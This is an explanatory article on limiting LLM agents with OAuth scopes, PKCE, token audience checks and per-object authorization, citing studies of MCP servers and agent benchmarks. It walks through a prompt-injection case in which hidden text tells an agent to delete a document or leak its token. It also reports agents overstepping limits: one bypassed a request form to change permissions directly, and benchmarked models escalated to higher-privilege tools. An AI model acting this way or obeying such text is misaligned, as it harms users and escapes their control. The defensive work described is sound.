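# OAuth scopes and fine-grained authorization as limits on what an LLM agent may do for a user

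## Why the check belongs outside the model

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses which tools to call to carry out a user's request. A tool is a function or web service that performs a task such as searching a mailbox, reading a file or deleting a record. To work on the user's accounts, the agent needs some of the user's authority. Two established methods limit how much it gets. OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act for her at another without sharing her password. It attaches named permissions, called scopes, to the access token that the program sends with each request. Fine-grained authorization checks, when a request arrives, whether the user may take that action on that particular object, such as a document. Both methods run in ordinary code outside the model, so they can refuse a request regardless of the model's output.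 This matters because text in an email, file or web page can lead a model to request actions that its user never wanted.

### The agent's loop

A language model produces text, and other code acts on that text, so the model cannot delete a file itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes the cycle that current agents share. The host, the program around the model, sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as `delete_document(id=42)`. The host executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another call.

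Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that servers use to offer tools to agents. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that perform actions. Documents often reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and puts them in the same input as the question.

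Suppose Anne asks her assistant to summarise a folder. The model emits calls to list the folder and read each file, and the host adds the files' contents to the model's input. One file, which came from a stranger, contains an instruction to delete document 42, written in white text on a white background. Anne does not see it, but the model receives it. If the model then emits `delete_document(id=42)`, the call is well formed and comes from the same model and session as the harmless calls before it. The document is deleted only if the host forwards the call and the document service carries it out, and either can refuse.

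### Instructions and data in one stream

The stranger's line is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material the model reads that causes it to follow an attacker's instructions. SQL injection, an older attack, also hides commands in data, but there is a dependable defence against it. A parameterized query sends the command and the user's values separately, so the database never executes a value as a command. Models have no such separation. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, that instructions and data share one channel, the context window, and that "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero."

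*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule in the agent's standing instructions, such as never to delete anything unasked, goes to the same model that interprets the untrusted file. A successful injection can therefore alter the safeguard along with the task. The paper also cites evaluations in which a model's verbal refusal did not reliably predict whether it would take the forbidden action, so an agent's statement that it will not delete files is poor evidence about the call it makes next. The paper acknowledges that the formal results it reviews do not show that any particular attack is undetectable, and that model-side defences can still help. It objects to treating those defences as the authoritative guarantee.

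It is harder to say how often the attacks succeed outside laboratories. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for LLM applications, as it had in the two earlier editions. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP admits prompt injection would not make the top ten if risks were ranked by raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it, because they would be low whether attacks were rare or well defended against.

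An outside check is also useful when no attacker is involved. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, a product leader who builds enterprise agents, describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, and without any prompt injection, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly. Vuppala concludes that the receiving system should refuse such a call whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning prompted it. Unlike an injection detector, this check does not need to diagnose why the model went wrong.

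### The confused deputy

Security engineers met this kind of failure decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler kept statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write anywhere in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records with debugging output.

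The operating system knew which program was asking and applied its rule as written, so no check failed. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given write. A confused deputy, in his sense, is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them.

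Hardy found the obvious fixes inadequate. Having the compiler reject the billing file's name would not protect the other sensitive files in the directory, or those engineers would add later. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and by Hardy's last count the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and authorize its use. The user would pass the compiler a reference to the output file, and a user who had no reference to the billing file could not pass one.

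Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, in which untrusted content uses the authority of the human at the start of the chain. The stranger who wrote Anne's file has no rights over document 42, but Anne's agent may, and the hidden line works by getting the agent to use them. The agent is in one respect a worse deputy than the compiler. A programmer could in principle find the line of compiler code that opened the debugging file and attach the right authority to it, but no line of an agent's code corresponds to "the deletion that Anne asked for", because the model chooses the tool and the arguments each time from an input that mixes Anne's words with the stranger's.

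The engineers could easily have given the compiler less authority. It needed to write one statistics file but had a licence for a whole directory. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder had set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which says that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They wrote that this mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. An assistant that summarises a folder needs only to read that folder. If that is all it can do, a successful injection may spoil the summary but cannot remove a document.

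Two further principles from the same paper apply to an outside check. Complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder add that engineers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering an earlier answer, since the authority may have changed. The principle of fail-safe defaults requires the system to refuse access unless a rule permits it. They justify this on the grounds that a rule that wrongly refuses access soon produces a complaint, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions lets requests through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

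### Deciding and enforcing

Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may have what it requests. Logging Anne in only authenticates her. Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request. In most of the failures described so far, the agent was who it claimed to be but lacked that authority.

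Saltzer and Schroeder pictured authorization as a wall around each object, with a door in it and a guard at the door. Modern systems often divide the guard's work between two components. A policy decision point determines whether a request is allowed, for instance whether Anne may delete document 42. A policy enforcement point sits in the path of the request, holds it until the decision arrives, and then passes it on or drops it. Either component can fail separately. If the decision point uses outdated rules, the enforcement point applies wrong decisions. If some requests travel by a path with no enforcement point, even correct decisions have no effect on them. A developer who instructs the model to consult a policy service before deleting anything has built a decision point without an enforcement point, since the model can issue the deletion without consulting the service. Hiding the delete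 tool from the model's list has a similar weakness, because a tool that remains callable still needs enforcement where it executes, as Millstone and colleagues note.

Vuppala cites design tenets proposed by NIST, the US standards institute, that would separate the component that decides what to attempt from the component that decides what the system allows. In an agent, the model decides what to attempt. The component that decides what is allowed can sit in the host, in a gateway between host and services, or in the service that holds the data. A check in the host covers only the calls that pass through it, while a check in the service covers every caller, including a buggy host. But the service usually has less context. Millstone and colleagues observe that it can establish what a credential may do, but not what this agent should do for this task.

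They built a gateway to fill that gap, a proxy that checks and trims both an agent's calls and the data that comes back. They tested it on imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track tasks and support requests. Prompted agents ran on four models with and without the proxy, and some tasks came from a red team that adapted its attacks to the agents' responses. A trial counted as a failure if protected data entered the model's input, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. Over 3,621 trials, the failure rate in the main comparison fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. When the researchers gave each cluster of tasks equal weight, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9.

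The size of that drop should be discounted somewhat. Part of it follows from the design, because the proxy removes protected data from responses and the evaluation counted the arrival of protected data as one kind of failure. Millstone and his co-authors also work at Redpanda, whose production system the prototype simplifies, and they left production write controls out of the evaluation. With the proxy, the share of tasks that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Even so, the share of trials that were both useful and safe was 21.8 points higher than with prompts alone in the weighted comparison.

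### What OWASP advises

OWASP calls the wider problem excessive agency. Its entry *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applies the term to damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the model to malfunction. The entry traces the problem to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, and Anne's assistant could have all three. Its developer may have chosen a document-reading extension that can also delete documents. The extension may connect to the document store through a privileged account that can reach every user's files, and it may delete files without asking anyone to confirm.

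The entry's remedies address these causes with fewer and narrower tools, the minimum OAuth scope, actions carried out in the specific user's context, and human approval for high-impact steps. It tells developers to "implement authorization in downstream systems rather than relying on an LLM" and cites the principle of complete mediation. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app developers on Android Developers, likewise says that the backend services behind a model's function calls should authenticate, authorize and validate every request themselves.

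In August, OWASP (2026) moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in its LLM Top 10. Practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of the ranking, and 6,639 recorded incidents made up the rest. The votes and incident data matched for this entry, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* by the security vendor Mend.io. The project leaders now advise teams to design the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when someone fools the model, and to stop trying to build a model that can't be manipulated.

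For models that can call tools, Mend.io also refers readers to OWASP's companion list for agentic applications. One entry covers identity and privilege abuse, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking the access they inherit. The security company Aikido lists the recommended countermeasures as short-lived credentials, permissions scoped to the task, isolated identities for agents and policy-enforced authorization on every action.

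An authorization check allows or denies one concrete request, with a named action and object, after the model has produced it. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agrees with the OWASP advice in principle but expects the industry to misread it as a call for more gates. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it anew at each run, and he would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. This is a fair point against reviewing an agent before release, but it applies less to a check made on each request. Fast feedback is also a weak substitute for the check when the action is a deletion that nobody can undo.

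### Three versions of one deletion

How much such a check achieves depends on what access Anne's agent has been granted and on what Anne herself is allowed to do. In each case below, the injection has fully succeeded, and the document service has received a request to delete document 42.

| Case | Does the token carry the delete scope? | May Anne delete document 42? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Irrelevant | Refusal |
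| B | Yes | No | Refusal |
| C | Yes | Yes, she owns it | Both checks pass |

Case A illustrates least privilege. Anne's token allows the agent only to read documents, so the service rejects any deletion request that carries it and doesn't need to check who owns the file. In case B, Anne has allowed the agent to delete documents, and the token carries that permission. Document 42 belongs to a colleague who has shared it with her only for reading. The scope would allow the deletion, but a second check uses stored ownership data for this particular document and blocks it.

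In case C, the token permits deletion and Anne owns the document. If she had clicked the delete button herself, the service would have been right to delete it, and her agent's request can look identical. Neither the token nor the ownership record shows that Anne asked only for a summary, which is the fact that would justify refusing. Preventing this deletion requires another control that either checks the request against the task she set or asks her to confirm it.

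## How an OAuth token limits an agent's requests

The refusal in case A depends on an access token that lets Anne's agent read documents and do nothing else. The agent obtains it through OAuth 2.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2012 as RFC 6749. Before OAuth, an app that wanted a user's files often asked for her password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft that is to replace RFC 6749, lists the drawbacks. The app had to store the password, it could reach far more than it needed, and the user could not cut off one app without changing the password and cutting off all the others.

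OAuth defines four roles. Anne is the resource owner. The client is the program that requests access, here the host that runs her assistant. The authorization server logs Anne in, prompts her for consent and issues tokens. The resource server holds the data, here the document service. The language model has no role of its own. OAuth treats the host and the model as one client, and the same token covers every action the model directs the host to take.

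### From consent to token

For an agent that acts for a person, the usual route to a token is the authorization code flow:

1. The host generates a long random string, the code verifier, and keeps it. It also computes a hash of that string, the code challenge.
2. The host opens Anne's browser at the authorization server. The request contains the client's identifier, the scope `documents:read`, a return address, a random `state` value that ties the reply to this request, and the code challenge.
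3. Anne logs in at the authorization server, which shows her which app wants access and what it wants to do.
4. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the return address with a short-lived authorization code.
5. The host sends the code and the verifier straight to the authorization server, which hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 2. If they match, it returns an access token.
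6. When the model asks for a file, the host calls the document service and puts the token in a header of the request.

The verifier and challenge are part of an OAuth extension called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). In its recommended form, S256, the challenge is BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier)), which cannot feasibly be reversed to recover the verifier. The authorization code travels through the browser, where another program or a wrong return address may expose it. A desktop app cannot protect itself with a built-in secret because every user has a copy of the app. With PKCE, a thief who has the code and the challenge still lacks the verifier needed to exchange the code for a token.

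*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that gave AI tools access to a user's workspace, including the power to delete documents. The server accepted altered return addresses and requests with no code challenge. An attacker could send the user a login link containing his own return address, receive the authorization code after she approved, and exchange it for a token to her account.

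The flow gives each party only part of the information:

| | Anne's browser | Host | Authorization server | Document service | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne's password | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Code challenge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Authorization code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Code verifier | No | Yes | Yes, in step 5 | No | No |
| Access token | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
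| Contents of the file | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### Keeping the token away from the model

OAuth does not enforce the last column of that table, so the host's developers have to enforce it themselves. They can do this because the model never needs the token. The model writes a call such as `read_document(id=17)`, and the host adds the credential when it sends the request.

If a developer puts the token in the agent's standing instructions, or a tool returns it in its output, the token becomes text that the model can repeat. An attacker could then hide a line in a file instructing the model to include the token in an email or in the address of a web page to fetch. With the token, he could call the document service from his own machine, bypassing any check in Anne's host. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with stolen tokens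 appear legitimate to the resource server, and that attackers may find tokens in a client's storage or a server's logs.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), tool servers that run on the user's computer and communicate with the host through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment, which usually means variables that the operating system passes to a program. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to print those variables, which would add the credential to the model's input even though no developer put it there.

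### The checks at the document service

The host treats the token as an opaque string, but the document service has to find out what it permits. It can ask the authorization server, a procedure known as introspection, or the token can contain the information in signed form. The common signed format is the JSON Web Token (JWT). The body of Anne's token might decode to the following, with full web addresses shortened to names:

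```json
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "anne",
  "aud": "docs.example",
  "client_id": "folder-assistant",
  "scope": "documents:read",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367800
}
```

The service first verifies the signature with the authorization server's public key. If someone has changed `documents:read` to `documents:delete`, verification fails. Next, the service checks that the issuer, `iss`, is an authorization server it trusts, since an untrusted server can also produce a valid signature. It then checks the expiry time, `exp`, which here is ten minutes after the time of issue, `iat`. The audience, `aud`, must name this service, so a token for Anne's calendar fails here even if it is genuine and current. If any check fails, the service returns HTTP status 401, which means that the client needs a valid token.

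The service compares the requested operation with the scope only after that. OAuth doesn't define scope names, so the document service and its authorization server must agree on what `documents:read` covers, and the service must enforce it.

In case A, the host forwards the model's call to delete document 42. The signature, issuer, expiry and audience are all in order, because the request comes from Anne's real agent with its real token. The scope is wrong, so the service replies:

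```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                  scope="documents:delete"
```

The service checks only whether the token's scopes allow the requested operation. Text in a stranger's file can't change those scopes, even if it misleads the model.

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured the difference such a check makes. Five small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) attempted each of 128 invented tasks ten times. The tasks involved files, calendars, mail and payments, and the material the model had to read contained a malicious instruction. After a model had read the instruction and produced its next call, Hagverdiyev saved that call and replayed it against services with different authorization rules. Every service received the same request, which removed chance variation between runs.

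The models chose an action outside the task 2,054 times. With a broad token, 1,649 of those calls succeeded, and the other 405 failed for unrelated reasons. With tokens limited to the task, none succeeded, even though the models were equally compromised in both conditions.

Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly enforced limit should produce exactly this zero, so the result is weak evidence of how well deployed services enforce theirs. The tokens were also narrower than an ordinary `documents:read`, because they named the permitted resources as well as the actions, and the researcher supplied these limits for every task. The limits' side effects were less predictable. The limited tokens never blocked a call that the task permitted. After a refusal, the model's next step was a permitted call or no call at all in 54% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model. The test did not check whether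 the final answer was correct.

A smaller trial used six tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The benchmark recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with limited ones. The agent completed the user's task in only 5 of the runs with broad permissions and 6 of those with limited ones, so the trial provides little evidence about agents that work well.

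### Why a scope only takes away

For a given document, let *U* be the set of actions that Anne may take and *S* the set that the token's scopes allow. The agent's effective permission *E* is the intersection of the two:

*E* = *U* ∩ *S*

If Anne may read, edit and delete the document, and the token carries only `documents:read`, then

{read, edit, delete} ∩ {read} = {read}.

If an organisation also limits the agent itself to a set of actions *A*, the agent's effective permissions are *E* = *U* ∩ *S* ∩ *A*. Adding scopes to the token enlarges *S* but doesn't change the user's own permissions, *U*. In case B, the token covers reading and deleting but the user may only read, so {read} ∩ {read, delete} = {read} and the delete request is refused.

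This result requires the service to work out both sets. Hardt and colleagues write that a token should give the client fewer privileges than the user has. They also list as an advantage of OAuth that the authorization server evaluates the policies once, when it creates the token, and the resource server then only needs to validate the token. Validating the token is enough if the service's scopes fully describe the user's rights, but `documents:delete` does not identify any document. If the document service checks only this scope, *E* equals *S*, and Anne's agent can delete her colleague's files. To prevent that, the service has to take the user's identity from `sub` and look up what Anne may do with document 42.

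Relying on the token also delays the effect of withdrawing access. Suppose the colleague withdraws Anne's access five minutes after the authorization server issues the token. A service that trusts the token alone will keep letting her agent in for another five minutes, until the token expires. Saltzer and Schroeder told engineers to distrust remembered access decisions of this kind.

Some agents use a token that isn't tied to a user. In the client credentials flow, a program authenticates as itself, and *U* becomes whatever the program's account may do. If that account can open every employee's files, as in the privileged connection OWASP warns about, the service has no record of which employee made the request, so it cannot apply that employee's limits.

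### Expiry and theft

A short lifetime limits the damage if a token leaks, but ten minutes may not be enough for a long task. The authorization server can therefore issue a refresh token along with the access token. The host sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token with the same or a narrower scope. An agent can keep working through the night after a single approval from Anne, so the lifetime of the refresh token matters more to her than the ten minutes in `exp`.

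If Anne disconnects the assistant, the authorization server can stop accepting the refresh token. The current access token is harder to revoke. A document service that verifies signed tokens by itself isn't notified that she has disconnected the assistant, so it will accept the token until it expires. Introspection can prevent this, but the service must call the authorization server for every check.

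Most access tokens are bearer tokens. Anyone who holds one can use it without further proof of identity or intent (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond OAuth*). In 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Salesloft's Drift chatbot to read data in customers' Salesforce accounts.

Sender-constrained tokens address this weakness by requiring the sender to prove that it also holds a private key. RFC 9449 defines one way to do this, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The host generates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the host signs a proof containing the HTTP method, the URL, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service checks that the key matches the fingerprint, that the proof fits the request and that nobody has used the identifier before. In Hagverdiyev's tests of an implementation,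 the service rejected a stolen token sent without its key, a replayed proof, and proofs for the wrong method or URL.

DPoP does not protect against prompt injection, however. Anne's host holds the key, and it signs the call that the stranger's text caused just as it signs any other. In the replay experiment, DPoP stopped no harmful calls that the scope check hadn't already stopped. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which often contains a tool's arguments.

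*ACLE-MCP* (2026) proposes a stricter gate that also requires a short-lived lease for the call and fresh evidence about the calling program's state. In its tests, a gate that only validated bearer tokens blocked none of six kinds of misuse, while the full design blocked all six. Much of that difference comes from the choice of attacks, because validating a bearer token doesn't check the program's state or the bounds of a call.

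### The MCP specification of July 2026

The MCP specification applies OAuth to agents that reach their tools through the protocol. The first version, in November 2024, required no authentication. According to Zhou and colleagues, the March 2025 revision added OAuth 2.1, and the June 2025 revision added mandatory audience checks. The newest revision is dated 28 July 2026, and WorkOS, a company that sells login and authorization software, describes it as current as of September. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) calls it a security-hardening pass that turns lessons from earlier failures, including confused deputies, into firm requirements.

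Authorization is still optional in MCP. When an implementation supports it over HTTP, the MCP server is the resource server, and the part of the host that connects to it is the OAuth client. If the client calls without a token, the server replies with a 401 that points to the server's metadata, which the client uses to find the authorization server. The client must use PKCE, and it must stop if the authorization server's metadata does not show PKCE support. If the authorization response identifies its issuer, the client must also check that the issuer is the authorization server it meant to use. This check prevents a malicious authorization server from getting the client to send it a code that a legitimate one issued.

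The audience rules protect users who connect their agent to several servers. Suppose Anne also connects her assistant to a recipe server run by a stranger, and this server and the document service accept tokens from the same authorization server. Without an audience check, the recipe server could present the token it receives from the assistant to the document service. RFC 8707 defines a `resource` parameter that names the server the client intends to use. MCP clients must send it when they request authorization and again when they request the token, and MCP servers must reject any token not issued for them. The parameter ties the token to the named server only if the authorization server supports it, but clients must send it either way.

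An MCP server also must not pass a client's token through to another service. If the document server stores its files with a cloud provider, it needs a separate token from the provider's authorization server, which it can get through token exchange in some setups. If the provider accepted Anne's original token, it would be accepting a token meant for the document server, and it could not tell whether her host or the document server had sent the request.

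Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the 403 reply in Case A is a scope challenge, which names the scopes that the operation needs. The MCP specification recommends that a client acting for a user respond with step-up authorization, in which the client combines the scopes it has already requested with the missing ones, sends the user back to the authorization server and retries the call if she agrees. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time and need more privileges as new information turns up.

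The stranger's hidden line failed to delete Anne's document, but it may still trigger a consent screen for `documents:delete`. If she thinks the request is part of the summary and agrees, the host retries the deletion with a token that allows it, which turns case A into case C. The token also keeps the delete scope for later calls. The specification lets clients handle the error in other appropriate ways, so a host could tell Anne that the deletion was refused and leave the permission unchanged. If the host does ask her for permission, it should at least show her the call that led to the request.

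The server issues a challenge only when a scope is missing. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) describes an agent that calls `delete_production_database` with a scope that the user granted three hours earlier, when she connected the server. The call passes every check, and MCP gives the server no standard way to find out whether she is still there to confirm the call.

### How many servers comply

The available measurements cover only parts of the specification. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 7,973 live remote MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records.

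The researchers then examined 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. On 114 of them, an anonymous caller could register a client with any return address. On 81, the authorization server accepted requests without PKCE or with a weakened form of it. All 119 had automatic client registration and let the researchers complete a login, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. The study appeared in May 2026, before the newest revision, which deprecates that kind of registration.

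*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers had no OAuth in July 2026, compared with about 70% in the larger study. The two studies found their servers in different ways, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the share without OAuth grew. Some servers without OAuth may still require a key. Many of the servers seem to be short-lived experiments, since 41.6% of those Padilla confirmed in one run were gone three days later.

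Whether a server is open may depend more on its hosting platform than on its individual developer. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers among those hosted by Smithery, which puts its own OAuth gateway in front of them, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. The sample was tiny, and the 35% seems to represent only seven servers.

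It is harder to count from outside how many servers perform the check that decides case A, because an investigator needs a valid token with too little scope and has to attempt a forbidden operation. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether servers enforce scopes or validate the audience. WorkOS says that implementers still widely omit both the `resource` parameter and audience validation. A server could pass every login-flow test in the May study and still delete document 42 for an agent with a read-only token.

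## Which scopes to grant

A document service can enforce scopes perfectly and still let Anne's agent delete files, if her token carries more scopes than the summary needs. The agent's developer usually decides which scopes to request, and Anne or her employer's administrator approves them. Under least privilege, the agent would get the smallest set that lets it finish the job, but that set is hard to work out. Services offer a fixed catalogue of scopes, many far broader than a single task requires, and the developer chooses from it before knowing what Anne will ask for. Some tasks can also be done with either of two sets, neither smaller than the other.

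Surapani and colleagues add that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them a wide range of tools and credentials at the start.

### What apps request and users approve

Microsoft 365 has more than 300 permissions that outside apps can request. Some differ by a single word. `User.Read` lets an app read the profile of the person who signed in, while `User.Read.All` lets it read the profiles of everyone in the organisation. With a delegated permission, an app can do only what both the permission and the signed-in user's own rights allow (*U* ∩ *S*). An application permission works without a signed-in user and often covers the whole organisation.

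In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which permissions these apps request. Microsoft's marketplace listed 8,232 apps, but even with other sources the researchers found both a usable description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. The Wikipedia app's installation screen showed some information about its permissions in Teams, but none in Word or on the marketplace. In mid-2025 Microsoft changed its security baseline so that an administrator must approve new third-party apps. The person who reads the consent screen may therefore not be the person who later gives the agent its tasks.

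The 1,069 apps requested between 1 and 32 permissions each, and apps with similar purposes differed widely. Almost 40% of AI translation apps requested a single permission, while others with similar functions requested 10 to 20. To find unusual cases, the researchers grouped the apps into 24 topics by their descriptions and ran three anomaly detectors within each topic. All three detectors flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%. A detector also flags an app that requests too little for its stated purpose or has an unusual but legitimate design, so the 13% isn't a rate of over-privilege. Closer inspection found apps with read and write access to a whole organisation's directories, calendars, chats and files, without a clear connection to their stated purpose.

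Elsewhere on the web, applications commonly request scopes they don't need. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a study by Dimova and colleagues in which 18.5% of OAuth deployments did this.

The connectors that link AI assistants to users' accounts have the same problem. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the minimum their tools required, and found six over-privileged configurations. ChatGPT's connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar advertised read-only functions but requested permission to modify and delete emails and events. Users approve a predefined set of permissions when they connect an account, and later calls go ahead without further confirmation. A careful user can learn from the approval screen that the connector could delete her mail, but not whether the assistant will ever need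 to.

### What agents do with spare authority

Excess permissions are common in computing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and says the excess persists because account holders never use most of it. Three benchmarks suggest that agents do use excess permissions, even without an attack.

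Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built ToolPrivBench from 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could complete it. Two models and then human reviewers checked this, so no task required a higher-privilege tool. During a run, the lower-privilege tools returned temporary errors such as a failed connection. The researchers counted the tasks in which an agent used a higher-privilege tool within five turns while a lower-privilege one remained untried.

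Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Even the models with low rates tended to switch to higher-privilege tools after errors. GPT-5.2 began with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two.

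Telling the models to prefer weaker tools and to retry before escalating reduced their rate of excess privilege, but the instruction worked less well after tools had failed. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably carry over to the choice of tools. Training one Qwen model to refuse harmful tasks cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of excess privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at the choice of tools worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

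*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models choose skills and tools. A skill is a written procedure that describes how an agent should do a kind of task and what it may do along the way. The benchmark has 60 skills and 174 tools across three domains (email, online shopping and file management), ranked in five levels of privilege that the models don't see. For each of 600 requests, a model had to pick a skill from short descriptions. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4, and the models failed mostly by choosing a skill with more privilege than the request needed. In another 1,543 trials, a model received the full text of the right skill and every tool in that domain, and had to pick only tools that the skill allowed. Failure rates in these trials ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%.

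The wording of requests made a large difference. When a request made clear what authority was needed, models picked the wrong skill 3.3% to 16.7% of the time. When the wording hinted at a broader job than the user needed, they failed 75.3% to 87.3% of the time. The scoring is strict, since any tool outside the reference set counts as over-privilege, even a read-only one. The skill-selection prompt also contained no instruction to use the least privilege. Still, models in the second test were shown the skill's limits and often exceeded them. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should enforce such limits where the tool runs.

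Both benchmarks rank tools by their power, but a weak tool can also expose private data that nobody asked for. If a user asks a banking agent to check her balance, one call is enough, yet the agent may also fetch her transactions and card details. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 720 requests in eight areas, including banking and healthcare, each with six tools. On average, all seven models tested made more calls than the minimum, from 1.18 times as many for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3's low figure is partly misleading, because that model also missed more needed calls than any other. The models made almost no extra calls when requests were precise, but made 2.7 times the minimum when the same requests were worded vaguely.

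Zhang and colleagues explain this with a cost calculation. Suppose that leaving out a necessary call is *r* times as costly as making an unnecessary one. The expected cost is then lowest if the agent makes every call whose probability of being necessary exceeds

τ = 1 / (1 + *r*).

If *r* is 9, the agent should make any call with more than a 10% chance of being needed. A vague request puts more tools above that threshold. The researchers offer this as an interpretation of the results and don't claim that models compute it. They also read each request literally, so a user might welcome some of the calls they count as excess. Of the five prompts they tried as remedies, an exact list of permitted tools worked best. It reduced excess calls without causing agents to miss necessary ones, but whoever writes the list must already know what the task requires.

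### When no grant is smallest

FORTIS and ToolPrivBench can score a choice as excessive because their designers ranked the options by privilege and removed unclear cases. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, asked whether such a ranking exists in real catalogues. The study uses Google's and Microsoft's published tables of the operations each scope authorises. Google's tables cover 23,852 methods in 517 APIs. Microsoft's cover 22,305 endpoint bindings, each linking an operation in Microsoft Graph, the main interface to Microsoft 365, to the permissions that allow it. Almost half of the Google methods list more than one sufficient scope, and one lists 73.

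Xu compares grants by the operations they authorise. Each scope *s* authorises a set of operations *M*(*s*), and a grant *F* of several scopes authorises the union of their sets, *A*(*F*). The grant is sufficient for a task *T* if *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*). One grant is smaller than another only if the other authorises everything it does and more. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is smaller. A task can therefore have several minimal grants, each authorising something the others don't.

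Reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, is such a task. Two scopes are each sufficient and minimal:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods authorised | 286 | 565 |
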